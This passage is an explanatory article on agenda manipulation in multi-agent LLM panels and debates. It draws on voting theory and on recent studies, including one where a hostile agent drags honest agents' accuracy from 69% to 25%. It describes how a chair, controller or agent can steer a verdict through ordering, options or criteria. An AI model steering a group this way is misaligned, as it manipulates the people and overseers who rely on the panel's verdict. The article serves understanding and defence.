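# Agenda manipulation in multi-agent AI deliberation and debate

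## What is agenda manipulation, and where can it occur among AI agents?

Agenda manipulation means shaping a group's agenda to get the verdict one prefers, without asserting anything false. A manipulator can influence which question the group answers, which options it considers, the order in which it considers them, or the criteria it applies, without having to change anyone's mind about the options. Political scientists have mostly studied the practice in legislatures and committees. It is also relevant to AI because developers now build systems in which several language models discuss a problem and settle on one answer, and these groups have agendas too, even if their designers gave little thought to setting them.

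An early example is a Roman Senate vote with only three options. The consul Afranius Dexter died violently in June of AD 105. It was unclear whether he had killed himself or his household had killed him, on his orders or out of malice. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). Pliny the Younger moved to acquit them, another senator proposed banishment, and a third proposed death. In *Letters of Pliny*, Pliny later asked a legal expert named Aristo whether he had handled the vote properly.

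The senators for death and those for banishment sat together on one side of the house. They planned to vote down acquittal together and then decide between death and banishment. Pliny objected and demanded a separate count for each of the three opinions. He argued that if one judge favored death, another banishment and a third acquittal, nobody would let the first two pool their votes against the third. He compared his opponents' plan to the public games, where a fighter chosen by lot sometimes sits out the first bout and then meets the winner. He also pointed out that the house had just refused to let a senator combine a proposal about the freedmen with one about the slaves. His opponents replied that acquittal would win if the votes were counted separately, and Pliny answered that this was no concern of the voters.

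He got his separate counts. But acquittal had far more supporters than either death or banishment alone, so the senator who had proposed death dropped his motion and supported banishment instead. His followers did the same, which left two options instead of three.

Pliny never plainly states which proposal won. Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, argues that it was banishment, and illustrates this with invented shares: 45% for acquittal, 25% for banishment and 30% for death. Under the original plan, the two harsher camps beat acquittal by 55 to 45. Banishment then beats death by 70 to 30, assuming that senators who wanted acquittal preferred exile to execution. Under Pliny's separate counts, acquittal wins with 45 if everyone votes for their favourite, but banishment wins by 55 to 45 once the death camp switches to it. Because the death camp switched, the Senate probably reached the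 same result as it would have under the original plan.

### The parts of an agenda

An agenda has four parts: the question put to the group, the options listed, the order in which the group takes them, and the criteria for judging them. Pliny changed the order by replacing a two-round vote with a single count. The other parts could also have been influenced. The debate might have gone differently depending on whether the consul first asked "did these men kill Dexter?" or "what should we do with them?", and the Senate might have reached a different sentence if it had weighed deterrence above mercy.

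An agenda-setter is anyone who sets or influences any of these parts, with or without a formal role. The consul ran the division in the Senate, but Pliny, who was just one of the senators that day, still changed how the house voted.

The political scientist William Riker called this sort of activity heresthetics, which *Populism, Heresthetics and Political Stability* (2009) describes as "the strategic manipulation of decision processes and alternatives". Riker thought much of this manipulation happens before any vote. In a passage that *An Intellectual Odyssey* quotes, he describes a "misty swamp" of everything people talk about as a possible subject for decision, from which politicians form the much smaller set of issues that the group actually considers.

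*Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* (Vannucci, 2022) draws a more formal distinction between an agenda's content, meaning the options it contains, and its structure, meaning the rule that sets the order in which the group examines them. A person can try to control either one. Suppose the group's preference is transitive, so it prefers A to B, B to C, and therefore A to C. Then A wins in any order, and controlling the structure achieves almost nothing. But an agenda-setter who controls the content can still make B win by leaving A off the list.

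The question and the criteria are harder to place in this scheme, because Vannucci's voters start with their rankings already formed. An AI agent often has no ranking until it forms one from the question and criteria in its prompt, so anyone who can edit those may change the preferences themselves.

Formal theories of group choice have usually taken the agenda as given. Vannucci notes that standard voting models treat it as a fixed part of the rule, so anyone who alters it changes the game the voters are playing. The same is true of judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine their members' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected claims. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes "bundling attacks", in which someone merges several issues into one to get a particular judgment accepted or keep it out, and adds that studying them also requires modeling the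 phase in which the group sets its agenda.

### Who can touch the agenda in an AI system

A panel is a group of AI agents that discuss a matter and then decide it by vote or consensus. Each agent is usually a large language model (LLM) with its own instructions. Typically, the agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, and then vote.

Panels differ a lot in how much of the agenda their members can change. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), agents arranged in a ring answer a multiple-choice question. Each round, an agent sees the original question, its own last answer and its neighbour's. No agent can reword the question or add an option, so whoever wrote the question controls nearly the whole agenda.

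The setup in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) leaves a bit more room for agenda manipulation. Five agents act as a national commission and spend 20 rounds choosing among three designs for universal health coverage under a spending cap: single-payer, a public option alongside private plans, or regulated multi-payer coverage. After each turn, an agent writes free text and a line recording its preferences over the three designs. It could use the free text to shift the criteria, for example by arguing that cost matters more than choice of doctor. It could also describe a fourth design there, but the preference line has no slot for one.

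Agents have the most room to manipulate the agenda when they write the options themselves. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) built a framework in which agents draft solutions, discuss them and then choose by vote, by consensus or through a designated judge agent. He compared having a panel improve a single starting draft with having every agent propose its own, and found that independent proposals improved task performance. His experiments measured accuracy and included no scheming agents, but the choice also matters for agenda power, because the agent that writes a single starting draft determines the first option everyone considers.

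In an AI debate, by contrast, AI systems argue against each other before a human or AI judge, who gives the verdict. (Researchers also often use "multi-agent debate" for what is really a panel with a vote at the end.) The organiser normally chooses the question and the answers that the debaters defend, and writes the judge's instructions. The debaters choose which points to contest. They can also propose a decomposition, a way of breaking the question into smaller ones whose answers settle it. If the judge accepts one debater's decomposition, that debater has in effect set part of the agenda.

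In another common arrangement, models score options against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Whoever writes the rubric has power over the result, and so does whoever sets the weight of each criterion, which is sometimes a model too. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) has agents revise their scores over three rounds, with no single agent making the final decision. It also describes an earlier procedure by Vahidnia, in which several LLM instances play experts and propose the weights. The procedure removes outliers and moves the remaining weights towards the group average until a standard measure of agreement stabilizes. An agent with an extreme proposal would have little influence, but a modest push in one direction might get past the filter, and nobody seems to have designed the procedure to prevent that.

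The last setting is a discussion with a chair, which is an agent or program that coordinates the others. In *Consilience* (2026), the chair is a "controller" that chooses among five moves. It can ask for a challenge to the leading option, ask the agent furthest from the group to explain its disagreement, ask the least-heard agent for a new fact or for evidence about an option, or end the discussion and call the vote. The controller may not choose a speaker directly or write anyone's message. But it sees every agent's current beliefs before it picks a move, so it can tell which option is ahead when it decides whether to end the discussion.

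*Position* (2026), a paper on how to coordinate groups of agents, divides agenda-setting power more explicitly. The user specifies the question and the list of hypotheses or policies. The coordinator decides which agent to consult next and when to stop, and it should continue only while another answer is worth the resources it takes. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility given the evidence so far. The utility function expresses the criteria for that choice mathematically, so whoever writes it is also an agenda-setter.

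Some systems let one agent decide the group's final answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a representative agent reads all the other agents' answers and combines them into one conclusion. On a multiple-choice test, it has to pick from the listed options, but with an open question, an agent in that position could also decide what the group had been discussing.

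### Majorities, cycles and strategic votes

A little voting theory explains why control over the order of options can matter at all. A majority of a group prefers one option to another if more than half of its members rank it higher. Suppose three agents must choose among the health designs above: single-payer (A), the public option (B) and regulated multi-payer coverage (C). Their rankings, invented for the example, are these:

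| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each agent's ranking is consistent, but the group's majority preferences form a loop, called a majority cycle. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three agents prefer another one.

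Suppose voters compare the options in pairs, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining option. If the first vote is A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is B against C, A wins the final vote, and if it is C against A, B does. The option that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can choose the verdict by choosing the order. A series of theorems on voting order addresses how far this power extends with more options and other procedures.

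All of that assumes sincere voting, in which each agent votes at each step for the option it prefers. If A meets B first and everyone votes sincerely, the verdict is C, Agent 1's last choice. If Agent 1 instead votes for B in the first round, B beats A and then C, and Agent 1 gets its second choice. Choosing a vote for its effect on later steps is called strategic voting. The senator who gave up on the death penalty did much the same thing.

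The cycle disappears if Agent 3 instead ranks the options C, B, A. B then beats both A and C, which makes it the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a one-to-one majority vote. If the agents vote sincerely on pairs of options, B wins in any order, so the chair can no longer change the result by choosing the order. But someone who could remove B from the list could still make C win. In Whitton's illustration, the Condorcet winner is banishment, which beats both of the other sentences head to head. Under Pliny's separate counts, with sincere votes, banishment would have come last.

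Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a test of whether language models vote strategically, but reported no model results. The model receives a true ranking of the options, the other voters' ballots and the voting rule, and then submits a ballot. A program tries every possible ballot to check whether any of them gets the model an outcome it ranks higher than the one from voting sincerely. They expect such opportunities to exist because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under any voting rule that doesn't involve chance, has at least three options, allows each of them to win and doesn't let one voter always decide the outcome, some voter in some situation gains by misreporting their preferences.

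Agenda manipulation is easily confused with strategic voting because voting theorists use "manipulation" to mean casting a false ballot that benefits the voter. A strategic voter accepts the agenda as it is, whereas an agenda manipulator changes what is being voted on without altering the ballots. The benchmark does include one agenda-related element, a priority order for breaking ties, which Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues fix in advance and treat as part of each election. Two-two splits are common in a panel of four agents, and whoever wrote the tie-breaking code might then be the agenda-setter.

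### Where the boundary runs

Lying is the easiest tactic to distinguish from agenda manipulation. A fact-checker with good enough sources can catch a liar's false claims, but would have found none in Pliny's case. Misleading people by selecting true statements is a grey area, but it changes what members believe about the options rather than which options they face.

Arguing for a wrong answer is also different from agenda manipulation, though the two can overlap. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed one hostile agent in a panel with three honest ones to answer multiple-choice questions. The hostile agent always argued for the same assigned wrong option, and the honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%. This shows that one persuasive agent can badly damage a small panel, but it is weaker evidence about agenda manipulation because the question and the options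 never changed. The researchers count framing among the hostile agent's possible tactics, along with misleading arguments and ambiguity, but the accuracy figure doesn't separate their effects. An agenda manipulator also need not want a wrong answer, since Pliny wanted an acquittal and the freedmen may have been innocent.

Agenda manipulation is a different security problem from hidden instructions, where an attacker plants text in material that a model reads and the model follows it as if it were a command from its operator. Ju and colleagues make a similar distinction between an insider, which can only send messages and declare its answer like any other member, and an outside attacker who tampers with prompts or communication channels. Agenda manipulation can happen in full view. The other members may read the whole proposal to take the options in a certain order, find it reasonable, and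 agree.

That openness makes some cases hard to judge. Suppose a hospital asks a panel which of two software suppliers to hire, and one agent correctly points out that neither meets the legal rules on patient data. It asks the panel to add a third option, to reject both and reopen the search. The agent has changed the agenda, will probably change the verdict, and may well prefer the new one, but it should still be free to object. A panel that treated every such objection as an attack could not challenge the question it was given or whoever set it.

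It is hard to distinguish this agent from a manipulator by motive. A fair test is whether it would have raised the same objection if the objection had hurt its preferred option, but that is hard to determine for a person and perhaps harder for a language model, whose stated reasons may not match what produced its output. Motives can also be mixed. Pliny had a decent argument that three incompatible sentences deserve three counts, and the argument also favoured his own motion.

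A more practical test is whether the verdict would change under another agenda that is equally faithful to the group's task. In the hospital case, the original question was not faithful because it left out an option that the law may require. A change in the verdict after the panel corrects the question is therefore not evidence that the agent who spoke up manipulated the agenda. The test should instead compare the corrected question with other fair versions of it, such as one that lists the three options in a different order or reverses the wording. If the verdict stays the same across those versions, the agenda did not decide it. In the three-agent cycle above, every order is equally faithful and each produces a different winner, so whoever chose the order determined the verdict.

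The test can show that a verdict depends on the agenda, which is a necessary condition for successful manipulation, but it cannot show whether anybody arranged the agenda on purpose. "Equally faithful" is simple to apply when two agendas are logically equivalent. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* explains that Franz Dietrich's work on "agenda sensitivity" examines whether switching between such agendas can change the collective judgment. When the dispute is over which criteria matter or whether to include a fourth option, people will disagree about which agendas are faithful, and somebody has to ask whoever set the task.

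Agenda effects are easier to test in AI groups than in a senate, because a developer can run fresh copies of the same models on several versions of the agenda, while senators would remember their first vote. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 82 models, with 20 trials per model for each of two logically equivalent descriptions of a voting dilemma. The models chose a particular option in 4.3% of answers under one description and 68.8% under the other. They answered without any discussion, so the gap might be smaller or larger in a panel.

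## How can the order of votes decide the winner?

With three options in a majority cycle, a chair can choose the verdict by choosing the order. With a fourth option, the chair can also lead the group to a result that every member likes less than something else on the list. Take three voters, who could be people or AI agents, with these rankings:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
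|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

A beats B, B beats both C and D, and C and D each beat A, all by two votes to one. C beats D by three votes to none.

Suppose the group uses the amendment procedure, in which it votes on two options at a time in a set order and the winner of each vote is paired with the next option. The chair announces the order C, B, A, D, and everyone votes sincerely. B beats C with the support of voters 1 and 2. Then A beats B with voters 1 and 3, and D beats A with voters 2 and 3. The group chooses D, although all three voters prefer C to D.

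Each of these votes was reasonable on its own. But C was eliminated in the first vote, so D was never compared with it, and by the time D entered, only A was left, the one option D can beat. Economists call D Pareto dominated because everybody prefers another option to it. If voters are sincere, the order C, D, B, A leads to A, the order A, D, C, B leads to B, and the order B, A, D, C leads to C, so the chair can make any of the four options win by choosing the order.

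### Voters who look ahead

Voters who know the order and one another's rankings can defend themselves by reasoning backwards from the last vote. With the order still C, B, A, D, the last vote is between D and the survivor of the earlier votes. D beats A but loses to B or C, so in the vote before, when A enters, a vote for A is in effect a vote for D. If A faces B, the real choice is between B and D, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B. If A faces C, the real choice is between C and D, and everyone prefers C. The winner of the opening vote therefore wins overall, so the opening vote is a straight choice between C and B, which B wins.

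Only voter 1 has to vote insincerely to produce this result. Voter 1 likes A best but votes for B over A, because A would later lose to D, voter 1's last choice. The group therefore ends with B instead of D, but B is voter 3's last choice.

The order can still decide the winner when voters are strategic. A wins under the order A, C, D, B, and C wins under the order C, D, B, A. A chair who expects voters to look ahead only needs a different order from the one that would work on sincere voters.

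Looking ahead is also demanding for voters, because each must know the whole order and everybody's preferences, and trust the others to reason the same way. Since Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reported no results for language models, it would be rash to rely on this defence in an AI panel.

### Which options can win

The limits of the chair's power depend on which options beat which. An option belongs to the top cycle if a chain of majority wins leads from it to every other option. In the example, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all four are in the top cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member, because no chain of wins can lead to an option that never loses.

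Under the amendment procedure with sincere voters, an option can win under some voting order if and only if it belongs to the top cycle. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, credit this result to the political scientist Nicholas Miller. An option outside the top cycle loses to every option inside it, so once a member of the top cycle enters the voting, only another member can eliminate it.

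The chair has less control over the result when voters are strategic. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. C covers D because C beats both D and A, the only option D beats. Under the amendment procedure, strategic voters never choose a covered option, so no order of votes can make D win.

The Banks set, named after Jeffrey Banks, contains every option that strategic voters would choose under some voting order. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) gives an equivalent test. An option X can win if there is a list of options, all beaten by X, in which each option beats all those after it and no rival that beats X also beats every option on the list. A passes with a list containing only B, because A beats B, and the rivals that beat A, C and D, both lose to B. The same test shows that B and C can win under a suitable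 order. D cannot, because the only option it beats is A, and C beats both D and A.

In the successive procedure, the group instead votes on the options one at a time and stops as soon as it accepts one. If it rejects every option before the last, the last one wins by default. According to Bredereck and colleagues, the parliaments that use this procedure include those of Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Norway, while the US Congress and the parliaments of Britain, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland use the amendment procedure.

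Under the successive procedure with the order D, A, B, C, the same three strategic voters adopt D while C is still available, even though they all prefer C to D and reason correctly. If they reached B, a majority would accept it over C. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they would accept A one step earlier to avoid that result. Voters 2 and 3 therefore accept D in the first vote, because rejecting it would leave them with A, which they like less.

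Barberà and Gerber prove that, when voters are strategic, any option that some voting order can make win under the amendment procedure can also be made to win under the successive procedure, but the reverse is not always true. Under the successive procedure, the option voted on first wins if it beats the outcome that would follow its rejection, while under the amendment procedure it must also survive every later vote. The table lists what a chair can obtain by choosing the order, assuming an odd number of voters and no ties in their rankings.

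| Procedure | Sincere voters | Strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The top cycle (in the example, all four options) | The Banks set (in the example, A, B and C) |
| Successive | The top cycle and sometimes other options (in the example, all four) | The top cycle (in the example, all four) |

### When a Condorcet winner can lose

"Sometimes other options" in that table includes the risk that sincere voters will reject a Condorcet winner under the successive procedure. This can't happen under the amendment procedure, because a Condorcet winner never loses a paired vote.

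The meaning of sincere voting isn't obvious when voters must choose between accepting one option and waiting for several others. Bredereck and colleagues assume that voters accept an option only if they prefer it to every option still to come. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, gives an example with three voters (options relabelled here). One voter ranks the options W, X, Y, Z, another ranks them Z, W, X, Y, and the third ranks them X, Y, W, Z. W is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by two votes to one. But if the chair takes the options in the order W, X, Y, Z, the group rejects W because only one voter prefers it to all the others. Two voters then prefer X to both Y and Z, so X wins.

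The two voters who rejected W did so because they hoped for an option they liked better, one for Z and the other for X. A chair who wants to defeat a popular compromise can therefore put it near the front of the list, when voters still have many other options to hope for. Bredereck and colleagues note that a Condorcet winner is certain to win only if it comes last or second to last.

Strategic voters don't fall for this. In Yang's example they would see that rejecting W leads to X, and two of the three prefer W to X. Barberà and Gerber prove that with strategic voters, both procedures give the same result in every order exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. (They also compare different majority thresholds, which bears on the choice of voting rule.)

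A designer can easily introduce the successive procedure into an AI panel by accident. The panel is using it if a coordinator goes down a list of candidate answers and asks the agents whether they accept each one. Agents that hold out for their favourites could then reject an answer that would beat every other in a direct comparison.

### McKelvey's theorem

Many decisions involve a continuous range of options. A budget, for example, can vary in its size and in how much of it goes to hospitals. Voting theorists represent such options as points in a space with one dimension for each issue. In the simplest version, each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it.

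McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that when such a space has two or more dimensions and every point loses to some other point under majority rule, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. With sincere voters, a chair could move from the status quo to her own ideal point, however extreme.

A majority can always agree to move outwards. Imagine three voters with ideal points at the corners of a triangle. Whatever the current proposal, some pair of voters prefers another point further from the middle. The chair offers that point, the pair accepts it, and she then offers a different pair a point further out still. Each vote pleases two of the three voters, but the group may end up at a point that all three like less than where they began, as happened on a smaller scale with D.

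The exception is a point that no other point beats. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain when one exists in two dimensions. A median line is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and a point is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it. Five voters meet this condition if one is in the centre and the other four form two pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. If one of those four moves slightly off its line, the unbeaten point usually disappears. With one dimension and an odd number of voters, small moves can't remove the unbeaten point, because the median voter's ideal point always beats every other point.

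McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result beyond preferences based on distance. It is enough for preferences to vary continuously and for no two voters' preferences to coincide in any small region. McKelvey also found that exceptions arise only under extremely restrictive conditions. Norman Schofield proved a related theorem for smooth preferences in 1978, and their results are now often called the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem.

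The word "chaos" overstates the chair's power. According to Feld and colleagues, she has total control only if she knows everyone's preferences and voters act on even tiny differences between proposals. Voters must also vote sincerely, whether or not they know what will come next. The chair must be free to introduce the status quo first and to make any number of proposals, however far apart they are.

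The agenda setter can lose much of her power when these assumptions are relaxed. Feld and colleagues measure this loss with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. The yolk shrinks to a single point when an unbeaten point exists, and it is small when the voters come close to having one. If the yolk has radius r, each vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from its centre, so k votes can move it at most 2kr. Moving the outcome from the centre to a point 10r away therefore takes at least five votes, and often more. For three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, getting almost 4r from the centre takes at least three votes, although the formula would allow two.

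These journeys also require proposals that swing back and forth across the space, more widely each time, so a rule against large jumps slows them considerably. Feld and colleagues give an example where r is 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 away from the last. At a distance of 10 from the centre, the chair can move the group only 0.58 further out in one vote, instead of nearly 2. At a distance of 30, she can move it only 0.2. Moving a group towards the centre, however, never takes more than two votes.

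If the chair must announce the whole order beforehand and the voters are strategic, she can move the outcome at most 4r further out than the status quo. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo to the vote last, so the winner has to beat it directly, and the limit falls to 2r. How far she can move the outcome in practice depends on the size of the yolk and how often cycles occur in real groups.

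### A setter who proposes as she goes

For a long time, theorists' fairly reassuring answer to McKelvey was that strategic voters who knew the agenda in advance could restrain the agenda-setter. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that this answer depended largely on requiring the agenda-setter to announce her proposals beforehand.

In this model, the agenda setter has no vote. In each round, she proposes a replacement for the current default. The group decides by majority vote whether to accept it, and the winning option becomes the default for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the group adopts the current default. The setter can adapt each proposal to what has just happened, but she can't commit to future proposals, and the voters know she will propose whatever suits her at the time.

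In the four-option example, suppose the setter ranks the options D, A, B, C, so the default, C, is her least favourite. If she has to fix her proposals in advance and the voters are strategic, the best she can get is A, by proposing A and then B. Voter 3 likes C best but votes to replace it with A, because keeping C would let B, voter 3's least favourite, win the next vote. The setter can't get D this way because C covers it.

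With three rounds and a free choice of proposals, she gets D. She can do this by always making the proposal she would make if the current round were the last. Ali and colleagues call this the setter's favourite improvement and write it as a mapping, φ. For any default x,

φ(x) = the setter's favourite among x itself and all the options that a majority prefers to x.

Only B beats C, so φ(C) = B. Only A beats B, so φ(B) = A. Both C and D beat A, and the setter prefers D, so φ(A) = D. Once D is the default she wants no change, so φ(D) = D. She therefore proposes B, then A, then D, and every proposal passes:

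| Round | Default | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | D | A | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | B | A | D | A | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | A | D | D | A | 2 and 3 |

Voters 2 and 3 reason correctly, although their individual votes look absurd. In the first round voter 3 helps replace C, its favourite, with B, its least favourite. In the second round voter 2 does the same, giving up B for A. Rejecting a proposal would use up a round without preserving the current default, and the setter would still have enough time to get A, which both voters like less than D.

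The voters start with C and end with D, although all three prefer C. They could have kept C by agreeing to reject every proposal. But in the last round the setter would offer B, and voters 1 and 2 would be better off breaking the agreement and voting for it. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voters could protect themselves by forming blocs.

Whether the setter always gets her way depends on a condition called manipulability. A decision is manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that she and a majority both strictly prefer. The example meets this condition because she and a majority both prefer B to C, A to B, and D to A.

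The main theorem for a finite list of options assumes strict rankings and an odd number of voters. With m options and at least m − 1 rounds, the setter gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable. The proof works backwards from the last round. A default x leads to φ(x) with one round left, to φ(φ(x)) with two, and so on. Each application of φ either moves the result up the setter's ranking or leaves it unchanged, and the result can move up at most m − 1 times.

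A small change in the setter's preferences can break the condition. Suppose she now prefers B to A, ranking the options D, B, A, C. She can still move the group from C to B, but no further. If she then proposes A, the voters know that accepting it leads to D. If they reject it, B will stand, because only A beats B and in the last round she would rather keep B. The voters are therefore choosing between D and B, and voters 1 and 2 choose B. The earlier setter got D because she preferred A to B, which made A the alternative to D. This setter could still get D if she could commit in advance to proposing A whenever B was the default.

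How often the condition holds depends on the decision. If the majority preferences contain no cycles, there is a Condorcet winner, and the decision is manipulable only if that winner is already the setter's favourite. With one dimension, the setter cannot get a majority to move closer to her ideal from any point between it and the median voter's. With two, she fails if her ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals span. But with three or more, Ali and colleagues show that the condition almost always holds when preferences depend on distance from an ideal point. Given enough rounds, the setter can then reach her ideal or come as near as she likes, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and her ideal is far from theirs.

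This gives her a reason to bundle issues. If a decision has two dimensions, she can add a third, even one on which the current position already suits her. Being able to move money or other benefits between voters helps her even more, because she can then always find someone to take from while making everyone else better off. In that case, three rounds are enough under any rule that requires a majority of no more than two-thirds.

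Switching to another common procedure doesn't help the voters. Ali and colleagues find that when the setter chooses proposals as she goes, the amendment and successive procedures lead to the same result. They find the same for a version in which she can move to adopt the current default and end the discussion. The differences that Barberà and Gerber identify matter when the order is fixed in advance.

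A setter benefits from a deadline because she can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer in the final round, and voters can trust that nothing will follow. Suppose instead that bargaining has no last round and ends only when the setter proposes the current default or the voters reject a proposal. Starting from C, she gets B and then has to stop. Voters would refuse to replace B with either A or D, because both would lead to D and a majority prefers B to D. A setter may therefore try to invent a deadline. Designers of AI panels often fix the number of rounds in advance, which gives this advantage to anyone who controls the proposals. The result assumes that one setter makes every proposal, so it does not carry over directly to a panel that picks its proposers at random.

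### What a chair needs to compute and know

Bredereck and colleagues show that when voters are sincere, a chair who fixes the order in advance does not need to try every order to find one that produces the result she wants. Four options have 24 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

For the amendment procedure, she first checks whether her option belongs to the top cycle. If it does, she finds a loop of majority wins that passes through every member of the top cycle, then orders the options so that each one beats the one before it and hers comes last. In the example, D beats A, A beats B and B beats C, so the order is C, B, A, D. For the successive procedure, she puts her own option last, then repeatedly adds to the front an option that no majority prefers to everything behind it. If no remaining option qualifies before the list is complete, no order will make her option win.

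With n voters and m options, the number of steps grows in proportion to n × m² for the successive procedure and n × m² + m³ for the amendment procedure. For five agents and ten options, those formulas give 500 and 1,500. Bredereck and colleagues suggest that the extra work may make the amendment procedure more resistant to control, but a difference of this size wouldn't noticeably slow a computer. The stronger argument for the amendment procedure is that the chair can choose the winner from fewer options.

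Missing information is a stronger obstacle to manipulation. Bredereck and colleagues prove that if the chair knows only part of each voter's ranking, working out whether her option could still win is NP-complete for both procedures, even when the order is already fixed. No known method solves every large case of such a problem quickly, but it remains manageable with a handful of options. Whoever runs an AI panel may also be able to ask copies of the same models for their rankings beforehand, which a parliamentary speaker can't do.

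Sometimes the chair can do very well without knowing anything about the voters. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) studies a committee that has to rank all the options, as a hiring committee might when deciding who gets the first offer and who is next if that person declines. The chair chooses which pair of options the committee votes on each time. If the committee has placed X above Y and Y above Z, X automatically goes above Z.

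The chair knows her own ranking but nothing about how the committee will vote. One result counts as better for her than another if it matches her ranking on all the same pairs of options and at least one more. She can always reach a result that no other attainable ranking improves on by this standard. Even if she learned all the votes afterwards, she would find no strategy that would have given her a better result by this standard.

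One way to do this is insertion sort, a standard sorting method. The chair starts with a vote between her two least favourite options, then adds the others one by one, working up to her favourite. She puts each new option to a vote against the highest-ranked option so far, then the next highest, until it wins or reaches the bottom. If the chair of the three voters above ranks the options D, A, B, C, the first vote is between B and C, and B wins. A then beats B, so A also goes above C without a vote, although C would have beaten it. Finally, D beats A and goes to the top, although B and C would both have beaten it. After three votes, the committee has adopted the chair's entire ranking.

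These are the same votes that the order C, B, A, D produces under the amendment procedure. The chair could find that order by reading her own ranking from bottom to top. Curello and Sinander show that this holds generally, because insertion sort gives the same final ranking as repeating the amendment procedure. Each repetition runs from the chair's least favourite option to her favourite, and the winner takes the next place in the ranking.

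The result assumes that a vote between two options comes out the same way whatever happened earlier, as it does when voters are sincere. Curello and Sinander point out that the chair could also be an adviser who asks a single leader to compare options in pairs and exploits inconsistencies in the answers. A program that ranks candidate answers by asking one language model to compare them in pairs could be manipulated in the same way if the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

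When the group needs only a single winner, knowing the voters' rankings can still help the chair. Suppose the chair of the same three sincere voters ranks the options C, B, A, D. If she starts with her least preferred options and works up, D beats A, B beats D, and B then beats C, so she gets her second choice. If she had known the voters' rankings, she could have used the order B, A, D, C and got C.

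## How often do real groups give an agenda-setter this power?

If a group has a Condorcet winner and its members vote strategically, the order of votes doesn't affect the outcome. The same is true of sincere voters under the amendment procedure. A chair's power therefore depends on how often groups lack a Condorcet winner, how well their members look ahead, and which procedure they use. Researchers have studied these questions in human groups since the 1970s, but the evidence on AI agents is newer and much less complete.

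### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft (*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, 1978). Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The club planned to settle the choice by majority vote at one meeting, and it asked Levine and Plott to devise an orderly voting procedure. They knew roughly what the other members wanted, and they designed an agenda to lead to the fleet they preferred.

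The club chose that fleet. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, reports that a different one was a Condorcet winner.

That could happen because Levine and Plott had voters choose between groups of options instead of using the amendment procedure. Palfrey illustrates the idea with three economists choosing a restaurant, which can be cheap or expensive and Italian or American. Suppose one likes expensive Italian best, another expensive American, and the third cheap Italian, which is also the second choice of the other two. Cheap Italian is then the Condorcet winner. If the group votes on price first and everyone supports the side that includes their favourite, "expensive" wins by two to one and cheap Italian is eliminated. If the group votes on cuisine first, "Italian" wins, and cheap Italian then beats expensive Italian. Whoever sets the order of the questions can therefore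 change where the group eats, even though the Condorcet winner is not part of any cycle.

Levine and Plott also tested such agendas in the laboratory, with committees of 21 people choosing among five options. Option A would have beaten each of the others, E would have lost to each of them, and B, C and D formed a cycle. Members knew only their own payoffs. They could talk, but could not state exact amounts, make threats, offer side payments or hold straw votes on later stages.

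Levine and Plott assumed that people choosing between two groups of options follow one of three rules of thumb. Some pick the group with their favourite, some avoid the group with their least favourite, and some pick the group with the better average. They used pilot sessions to estimate how many people follow each rule, then designed agendas to produce particular winners. If everyone had known each other's preferences and looked ahead, option A would have won every time. Predictions based on the three rules failed for only one agenda, where A did win, and that committee was the only one whose members could hold a straw vote on the later stages.

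One committee is weak evidence, but the result makes sense because the straw vote gave members the information they needed to look ahead to later votes. Levine and Plott claimed only that an agenda can control a decision "within a range of circumstances", and they did not know how wide that range was.

### Committees with and without a chair

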